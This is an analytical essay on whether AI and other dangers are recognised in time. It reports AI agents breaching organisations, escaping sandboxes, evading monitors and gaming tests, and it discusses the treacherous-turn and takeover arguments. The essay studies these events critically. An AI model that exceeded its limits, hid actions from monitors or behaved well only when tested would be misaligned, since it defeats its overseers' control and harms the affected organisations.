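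To adapt to each new AI risk, people have to identify it, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release new models in stages to give others time for these steps. They also warn that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage could be permanent. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects, so identifying a risk doesn't guarantee that the other steps will follow quickly.

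In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that making the most of "adaptation buffers" is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop advanced AI models from spreading. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, an interview with her, describes such a buffer as the period between the first demonstration of a capability, usually at high cost, and its wider availability. Toner was responding to the argument, made by some people worried about AI safety, that governments must stop the spread because terrorists might use advanced models to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons.

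Toner's proposal partly answers the worry that understanding comes too late. The closed model is a warning, and past delays give a rough idea of how long people have to act on it. This is a much better warning than people had about asbestos or CFCs. But the buffer is useful only if someone tests the closed model thoroughly and tells the people who need to prepare. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may not notice every dangerous capability before a model is widely used. There would also be no buffer if an open-weight model had a capability first.

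### The case for resilience and open models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the danger grows as fast as the models improve. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to rebuild them and reorganise the work. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly too, because people take time to change how they work. If they are right, society has much longer to adjust than the pace of model releases suggests.

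They oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful models. It would need the cooperation of nearly every capable developer in every country, and one leak could defeat it. It would also concentrate power in a few companies, and if everyone depended on the same few models, a single fault could affect every user.

A model also rarely has enough information to tell whether a request is harmful. If it is asked to write an email that tells someone to open an attachment, the email could be for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on email filters and browsers, which can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. They call their alternative resilience, which means having many separate defences so that society can cope when one fails or when something unexpected happens.

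Restricting open models would sacrifice benefits, several of which UK AISI lists. A company can run an open model without sending its data to anyone else and adapt the model to its own work, and the developer can't change or discontinue the company's copy. Researchers can study the model's weights, which some safety research requires.

Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used an open GLM model to defend itself, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

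Defenders of openness, including Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in 2024, also argue that critics should count only the risk a model adds. If a criminal could learn the same thing from a search engine, or if existing defences would stop the attack anyway, the model adds little risk. OpenAI used similar reasoning for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. It had trained them to be as capable as possible in biology, and judged that publishing them would add little risk because another open-weight model already performed about as well.

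This is a fair test of a single release, but small additions can build up. If each of ten releases makes an attack 10% easier than the one before, none of them looks important, but together they make it about 2.6 times as easy. To notice the total increase, people would also have to compare each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2022.

The case for resilience seems strongest for software, where one repair can protect millions of users. It is weaker where defences take years to build or the harm is permanent. In those cases, even a short delay in publishing a model could be valuable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how openly to release each model after rigorously assessing its risks.

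### How much AI helps novices in a laboratory

Such assessments are difficult because a model that does well on written questions may be of little use to someone doing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone, and gave them laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps needed to make a virus.

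In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the main test. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

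This is good evidence against the claim that models of that generation could turn any novice into a virologist. It is weak evidence about newer models, because the trial took place in the summer of 2025. The paper came out in February 2026, a month after the release of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores 148 on Epoch AI's general index. OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model in mid-2025, scores 147. The index doesn't measure laboratory skill, but the comparison suggests that a careful trial can take longer than the buffer lasts. People would then learn how dangerous a capability is only after it had become freely available.

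### Why AI models are harder to control than nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which achieved more than the Baruch Plan, works partly because bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium. Inspectors can measure this material and check whether any is missing.

Model weights are much harder to track. Kimi K3's take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, so they fit on a portable hard drive. Copying them leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. South Africa could show inspectors that it had dismantled its bombs, but a government that promised to delete a model could hardly prove that it had kept no copy.

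The computers that train leading models are easier to find. Developers need many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Governments can track large chip sales and see the data centres in satellite images. But running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it. The 64 chips in Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 would fit in a few cabinets in an ordinary server room, and smaller models run on a single chip. By controlling hardware, governments could slow the training of new models and limit how many copies of the largest models people run, but they couldn't take back the weights that people already have.

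## Whether dangerous AI behaviour would be recognised before control is lost

A closed model gives people a few months' warning of what criminals will be able to do with an open one, but it may give much less warning of what AI systems will do by themselves. Companies now run models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In 2026, some of these agents broke into organisations unconnected to their tasks. People might be unable to stop future agents that were much more capable, so developers and governments would have to recognise the danger before they lost control.

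### Why there may be no agreed alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people will never agree in time that the danger is close. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI. Artificial general intelligence is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

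Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. He thinks those with the actors held back because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows the others have heard it too, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

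Eliezer Yudkowsky expects every sign of AGI to be arguable, just as smoke doesn't always mean fire. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that computers had improved and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait for certainty will act when it is "too late to help much, in the best case", a line quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

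One reader of the essay pointed out that someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if a breakthrough has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year, a sensible forecaster will predict every year, until it happens, that it is 20 years away on average. Throughout that time, the chance of it happening within the next five years is about 23%. So a forecast that never gets shorter doesn't show that there is plenty of time.

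Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. This suggests that people could partly remedy the problem by choosing a warning sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and agreeing how to respond to it. AI companies try something like this when they publish a list of dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require.

Part of Yudkowsky's prediction now looks too strong. He wrote that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid, but the heads of leading AI companies now say publicly that it is. He allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrived, but expected experts to still disagree then, which makes the prediction hard to refute. The prediction also concerns when AGI will arrive, whereas a break-in by an AI agent is an event that investigators can date and describe.

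### Systems that behave well until they no longer need to

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a different reason why warning might fail. An AI system whose goals conflicted with its developers' goals would do best to cooperate while it was weak, because they would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. It might behave better as it became more capable, so people would conclude from experience that smarter systems are safer. Once it was strong enough to resist its developers, it would no longer have a reason to cooperate. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

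More testing may not help developers tell whether an AI system is safe. Suppose they think a new system has a 60% chance of being safe, a 30% chance of being unsafe in a way that tests would reveal, and a 10% chance of being unsafe but well behaved in every test. If it passes, they can rule out the second possibility, and the chance that it is safe rises to 60/70, or about 86%. More tests of the same kind would not change this. To become more confident, they would need other evidence, for example from studying the system's inner workings.

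Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who often debates Yudkowsky, doubts that systems would hide what they can do. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that developers constantly train models to produce impressive results, so training would eliminate any model that held back. He also thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance, in weaker systems. His argument about training seems right for hidden abilities but is less reassuring about hidden goals, because a model could consistently do excellent work and still behave differently once nobody could correct it.

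### A point of no return before any visible catastrophe

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is when people trying to reduce the risk of AI takeover can no longer reduce it much, rather than when the takeover happens. He argued that this point could come years before any AI system controls anything.

He gives three examples. In one, a company has safely contained a superhuman system, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), and rivals will build and release their own before anyone can convince them of the danger. In another, weaker systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI has become good at little except persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously.

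In the flooded basement, likewise, the boiler ran normally for four hours after the last moment when calling the plumber could have saved it. Kokotajlo's second example is also an instance of Collingridge's dilemma, with far worse consequences if it goes wrong.

Kokotajlo's date marks when a particular group of people loses its influence. A government might still act after the campaigners had given up, so the date is not quite a deadline. Kokotajlo also accepts that influence might fade over several years, and might already be fading. In that case there would be no single date, and people would lose some options while keeping others. The idea is a good reason not to wait for a visible catastrophe, but it doesn't show how much time is left.

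### The case for smaller failures first

Christiano had set out the main alternative in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018). He expected a "slow takeoff", meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it doubled over any one-year period. Even that would be far faster than today's growth of roughly 3% a year, since doubling in four years takes about 19% a year.

He argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact. He therefore expects weaker systems to transform the world before the strongest ones exist. He says this pattern has usually held in the past, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He thinks the best counterargument is that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees with only slightly different brains. He replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for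 their ability to do science, whereas developers make each AI model as useful as they can.

According to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Christiano expects several organisations to adopt each small advance before the next one builds on it. If so, weaker systems will be widely used, and their failures should show up first. In 2022 Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people must succeed on the first critical try, since no one can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that kills everyone, but he argued that researchers could learn a lot from the earlier failures of weaker systems.

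He also conceded that there might be no fire alarm, that AI systems might seize power abruptly, and that companies could probably build profitable products without solving alignment. Small failures would then teach researchers something without forcing anyone to fix the underlying problem. He had once thought humanity had about a 50% chance of rising to such a challenge, but the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his estimate.

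AI capabilities have grown more or less steadily so far. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) argues that the sharp jump Yudkowsky expected hasn't arrived, even though developers already use AI heavily in their own research. One of its readers objects that danger may still rise suddenly even if capabilities grow steadily. For example, several generations of models might be harmless because they can't evade their developers' checks, and then a slightly more capable one might be able to.

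Christiano seems to have become less confident that takeoff will be slow. In 2022 he gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Another reader of the 2026 post reports, second-hand, that he recently gave a slow one only a 40% chance. Nobody can yet settle the question by his definition, because neither kind of economic doubling has happened.

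### Tests that no longer measure the strongest models

If danger can appear suddenly, people need good measurements of how close they are to it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by the hours a skilled person would need and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate was about three and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and about twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Mythos Preview, METR said only "at least 16 hours". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

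A test can't rank models that pass nearly all of it. METR can add longer tasks, but these take longer to write and to try out on people. By recent estimates, the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a test with tasks of up to 64 hours would stay useful for only eight months longer than one that stopped at 16 hours.

These tests measure a model's abilities but not whether it will misuse them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, put models in situations where they could secretly break their instructions. Special training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 did so from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, o3 wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Models also misbehaved less when they recognised a test, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition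 of tests rather than better behaviour.

A system can behave differently when it is being tested without plotting to deceive anyone. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test lasted. Regulators missed this for years, and the fraud began to emerge when researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can likewise monitor their models' everyday work, but someone has to check that the monitoring is complete. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that OpenAI's agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The two groups had found this and other weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year.

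### Forecasts and the doubts about acceleration

Expert forecasts of AI progress have been a poor substitute for measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and forecasters with strong records, reported in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an average chance of 8.6% that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the forecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

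The surprise was about test results, and many researchers doubt that these will lead to runaway acceleration, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey last spring, experts who thought AGI would arrive this century gave a median date of 2050.

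The doubters have a reasonable case that being good at short, well-defined tasks doesn't make an agent good at research, though two papers are a small sample and the agents have probably improved since. If the doubters are right, people have longer to prepare for the most extreme outcomes. But an agent can do harm without being a good scientist, and the incidents of 2026 involved no runaway acceleration.

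### How quickly people noticed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI thought it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

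Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access.

| Incident | When it happened | When people noticed | Public disclosure | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
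| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July | OpenAI contained the agents, then paused some training for two weeks |
| OpenAI's research model | 20 September | Apparently the same day | By 25 September | OpenAI paused work with its most capable models for 11 days |

The first breach at Anthropic went undisclosed for at least three months, nearly the time it takes for the task length METR measures to double. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to establish that its agents were probably responsible, and Hugging Face had announced the breach four days before that. By September the delay had fallen to hours. Companies seem to be learning, but three incidents are too few to show a trend, and a company can spot a problem more easily in its own training system than on someone else's network.

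The table also includes only incidents that someone found. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and The Straits Times reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. At least some of them probably didn't know about it until then. These incidents were minor compared with losing control, but they show that agents can act outside their limits for some time before anyone notices.

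### Pauses, pledges and the voluntary accord

The incidents did change how companies acted. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. According to Reuters, in late September OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

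During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's findings that the agents got out, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. OpenAI has also told METR and Redwood that it repaired all the weaknesses they found that affected the safeguards it has in operation, but both say they haven't verified this.

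One of the flaws found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Its programmers had fixed the fault in February without realising it was dangerous, and they didn't release a new version. The fix therefore protected few people in the months before anyone recognised the danger.

An 11-day pause delays the next model by about 11 days, so its value comes from the repairs made during it. A longer pause would set a company back much more if its rivals kept going. Anthropic had once pledged to stop developing models if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company dropped this pledge from its safety policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some training briefly that summer, but it was no longer committed to pausing when that would put it far behind its rivals.

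In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Rivals were now saying openly that they saw the same danger, which was close to the public signal Yudkowsky had thought would never come. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

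On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. Barrett and Dannenberg's poker-chip games are a discouraging precedent, because most players broke their pledges when the threshold was very uncertain, and AI companies don't know where their threshold is either. But the players faced no penalty, whereas auditors can expose a company that breaks its word, and customers may punish it.

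### Whether the response was fast enough

By historical standards, companies responded quickly. British officials took more than thirty years to ban asbestos after they understood its dangers, while OpenAI was pausing training within about a month of tracing the Hugging Face attack to its agents. This supports Christiano's hope that smaller failures will come first and that people will learn from them.

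Smaller failures help only if they come early enough, resemble the larger danger and persuade the people in charge. The incidents seem to have persuaded several company leaders, though not all of them and not the American government. They only partly resemble a loss of control. Agents got past their restrictions and worked together without permission, as a more dangerous system might. But they seem to have been after information about a test, and they made little successful effort to hide. A company that becomes good at catching such agents may still miss one that behaves well whenever anyone is watching.

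Nobody can estimate when it would become too late to act, so the speed of the response doesn't show whether the warnings came early enough. How companies responded is easier to judge. They repaired particular faults within days or weeks, but they chose when to stop, what to fix and when to start again, and outsiders haven't confirmed all the repairs. This is adequate as long as every danger can be fixed in a short pause that its developer is willing to take. If fixing a danger required a year's pause, nothing agreed so far would oblige a company to take it while competitors carried on.

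## Acting before a problem is understood

People may not recognise a danger until it is too late to prevent it, so they sometimes have to act on a suspicion. But early action costs money and occasionally kills people, and many suspicions turn out to be wrong. A proposal for early action therefore needs to keep the expense and the risk to life acceptable even if the suspicion is wrong.

### The precautionary principle

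The best-known proposal is the precautionary principle. Governments accepted a mild version in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). They agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures. This removes scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but a government can still decline to act because the damage would be minor or the remedy too expensive.

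In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and campaigners meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin called for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even minor or reversible harm. They wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof. In the strictest versions of this approach, regulators ban an activity unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk.

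Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, British officials in 1898 could have required ventilation in asbestos works without waiting for proof that the dust was deadly. Under the strictest version, they would have closed the works until the owners proved the dust harmless, which would have saved many lives. But the same rule would have kept penicillin from dying patients in the 1940s while doctors tried to prove it was safe.

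### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Suppose a government is worried about an old nuclear plant. If it keeps the plant running, the reactor might melt down. If it burns coal instead, the smoke will kill people, and if it rations electricity, some people may freeze in winter. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm would forbid all three.

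Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people tend to look at one risk at a time. They mind a loss more than a missed benefit, they remember vivid disasters, and they trust nature more than new technology.

The legal scholar Noah Sachs defends the strong version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He says that it makes companies research the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed, and that it doesn't ignore trade-offs or require people to eliminate all risk. His argument works well for a new pesticide if farmers already have others that work, because a few years' delay does little harm. It is weaker for a new antibiotic, since patients may die during the delay. Someone still has to compare the risks on both sides, as Sunstein recommends.

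Sunstein accepts the mild version, which he calls a truism but a useful one against people who demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps until it was sure that global warming was really a problem.

He would match the response to the evidence, with more research when the evidence is weak, public disclosure when it is somewhat stronger, and regulation when it is stronger still. This is sensible if there is time for each step. If research and disclosure take five years each and the closing time is eight years away, regulation will start two years too late. So the right response depends on how fast the problem is growing as well as how good the evidence is.

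### Resilience instead of prediction

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted that people could foresee most dangers. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. Banning a suspect drug is an example of anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

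Suppose a town faces 100 equally likely dangers, and exactly one will strike. It can afford either complete protection against 10 of them or an emergency service that halves the damage from any of them. The protection has a 10% chance of covering the danger that strikes, so it prevents 10% of the damage on average, while the emergency service prevents 50%. The protection is the better choice only if experts have a better than 50% chance of including the right danger among the ten.

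Wildavsky also valued small experiments. According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, he wanted large numbers of people to take small risks, so that they would discover dangers before society committed to a response. He thought central safety rules prevent this kind of learning.

He had defended risk-taking before, in a letter written four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". The accident was the kind of error his approach relies on. The reactor partly melted down, but it exposed the public to so little radiation that *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected deaths at zero. Operators and regulators could then improve training and equipment.

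Resilience works only if people can survive their errors. If half the damage would still destroy the town, the emergency service is useless, and even a 10% chance of complete protection is better. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so he would probably have accepted this exception. But he gave no easy way to recognise such a danger in advance.

The errors also have to show up quickly. A builder who tried asbestos board in a single house in 1950 would have noticed nothing wrong for decades, and by then other builders had used it in thousands more. Toner's adaptation buffers for AI partly address this, because they give people advance notice of the dangers they will face.

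### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge's remedy for his dilemma was to assume that people will make mistakes, and to favor technologies and decisions whose faults would show up soon and whose consequences people could easily undo. He was wary of very large projects that take many years to build, because their owners spend most of the money before learning whether they need what they are building.

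Suppose an electricity company expects to need ten units of generating capacity. It can build one large plant for $10 billion or ten small ones, one after another, for $1.2 billion each. If demand grows as expected, the small plants cost $2 billion more. If only half the demand appears, the company can stop after five and spend $6 billion instead of $10 billion. The small plants cost less on average unless the company is more than two-thirds sure that it will need all the capacity. The company pays the extra $2 billion for the ability to change course, which has a value much like the quasi-option value of leaving a valley undeveloped.

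This advice also limits the harm from false alarms, because a company that can easily change its technology loses little by responding to a mistaken warning. But it works only for choices that somebody makes. Modern life came to depend on fossil fuels gradually, as millions of people bought cars and boilers, without anyone deciding that it should.

Making a rule easy to repeal in case it proves unnecessary can also weaken it, because a government can just as easily repeal it when it is necessary but unpopular. This is why Levin and colleagues want climate policies that later governments would find hard to undo. Collingridge's advice therefore seems better suited to choosing a new technology than to protecting people from an established danger.

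### Earlier controls and protective technologies

Parson is less willing to wait for a technology's faults to appear. He proposes that official risk assessments cover dangers that scientists can't yet establish by their usual standards. Assessors would ask how people might want to use a new capability, and say how uncertain their answers were. Regulators would step in earlier, sometimes by restricting research itself, and accept that some controls would prove excessive.

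His example is gene editing. When he wrote, companies were starting to sell kits for about $200, and enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to design microbes at home. He argues that once that many people have the tools, governments can do little except hope for the best.

Regulators would need the power to loosen controls as well as tighten them, so that controls prompted by a false alarm don't become permanent. They would also need more freedom to decide what their rules cover. Parson admits that this would move some power from elected politicians to technical experts, and that companies would need a fair way to challenge the experts' decisions. These are serious drawbacks, especially if the experts are often wrong.

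In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. He doubted that people could permanently stop a useful technology, but thought they could slow dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. If a new biological weapon were eight years away and a defence against it ten, people would be exposed for two years. They could close that gap by delaying the weapon, speeding up the defence, or both.

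This approach can waste little effort if the alarm proves false, because better ventilation and faster vaccine production would reduce ordinary influenza even if nobody ever built the weapon. But the same work may help attackers as well as defenders. Some virologists have altered deadly influenza viruses so that they could spread between mammals, partly to help people prepare for a pandemic. Other experts feared that an escaped virus would start one, and the US government suspended funding for such experiments in 2014.

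### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The cost of these proposals depends partly on how often alarms are false. For its 2001 collection of ignored warnings, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received no suitable ones. The second volume, in 2013, included a search for such examples in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. That paper built on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), a study they had published with a third researcher.

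They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few authors critical of regulation, including Wildavsky. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

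| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a corn disease that American officials expected to return in 1971, and the swine flu of 1976. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms should not stop people from taking warranted precautions.

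Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the original study's criteria labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Some of the verdicts do seem to favour regulators. Hansen and Tickner counted the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes it as generally safe. In defending the caution about nuclear power, they cited the high cost of its electricity, which isn't a danger to health.

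The definition also makes a false alarm hard to establish, because it is much easier to find harm than to show that there is none. The share of false alarms therefore depends mostly on the 32 unsettled cases, which bring the total to 64 when combined with the real risks and the false alarms. That share would be 6% if all 32 were real risks, and 56% if all 32 were harmless and regulators had acted on every one.

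The study undermines the critics' favourite examples, which included global warming, acid rain and ozone loss. But it can't show how often precautions are unnecessary. To find that out, researchers would have to start with a list of precautions chosen regardless of whether anyone had complained about them.

Two of Hansen and Tickner's own cases count against their suggestion that regulators can catch unnecessary rules quickly. The United States required a cancer warning on products containing saccharin from 1977 until 2000, although the way saccharin causes cancer in rats doesn't appear to apply to people. The FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 and didn't allow irradiated spices until 1983. Neither mistake did much harm, since people had other sweeteners and other ways to keep food safe.

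### A vaccine for an epidemic that never came

The swine flu alarm did more damage. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million.

One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. A mistake would then have been easier to correct, because a vaccination can't be undone. Others thought distributing the stored vaccine would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

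About 40 million people had the injection, and the epidemic never came. But about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. That works out at 200 to 400 cases, of which fewer than 40 would have occurred anyway. Officials knew of 107 cases, including six deaths, when they suspended the programme in mid-December. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

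Some researchers argued that publicity had led doctors to report more cases among vaccinated people, but in 2003 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence favoured a real link. Hansen and Tickner accept that the programme did harm but argue that the decision was reasonable given what scientists knew at the time. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans. If there was even a 1% chance of a similar pandemic, and vaccination would have halved the deaths, the expected number of lives saved was 350.

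The decision to continue the programme as the evidence changed is harder to defend. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four of them developed only minor symptoms. Officials knew of this result and reconsidered the programme several times, but didn't stop it until people had been harmed.

Harm from precaution can be much harder to attribute. The risk analyst John Graham blamed precaution after Three Mile Island for making the United States more dependent on fossil fuels. Parson cites an estimate that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010, compared with a projected total of about 4,000 deaths from the Chernobyl disaster. But Hansen and Tickner point out that American utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 reactor projects by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, largely for financial reasons. Precaution can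 therefore explain only some of the deaths from coal.

### When early action is worth its cost

The timing condition suggests a rule of thumb for acting on a suspicion. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, and L the loss if it is real and people wait for better evidence. Acting now costs C, and undoing the precaution after a false alarm costs a further U. If the precaution works, acting now is better on average when

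p × L > C + (1 − p) × U

L depends on whether people can wait for the evidence and still respond before the closing time. If they can, L is only the loss from responding later. If they can't, L is the full damage, or the cost of repairing it if repair is possible.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that solvent from a factory is seeping towards a town's wells. A study would settle this in two years, and the factory needs one year to switch to another solvent. If the solvent is seeping, it will reach the wells in two and a half years, so a switch that waits for the study would be finished six months too late. Switching costs $1 million, switching back costs $0.5 million, and losing the wells would cost $20 million. The table shows what happens if one of these facts changes.

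| Situation | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $4 million | $1.4 million | Act |
| The solvent takes five years to reach the wells | $0.2 million | $1.4 million | Wait |
| The factory can switch in three months | $0.2 million | $1.4 million | Wait |
| The town can repair the damage for $4 million in all | $0.8 million | $1.4 million | Wait |
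| Switching back costs $10 million | $4 million | $9 million | Wait |

Early action is worth more when a problem grows quickly, the response is slow and the damage is hard to reverse, but less when the precaution is itself hard to undo.

Preparing to act may cost less than either acting now or waiting. If the factory could spend $0.2 million now to test a substitute, and could then switch within three months if the study found a leak, the average cost would fall to $0.4 million. Preparing this way shortens the response time without committing anyone to the full remedy. In 1976, storing the vaccine would have been the best course if health workers could have distributed it fast enough.

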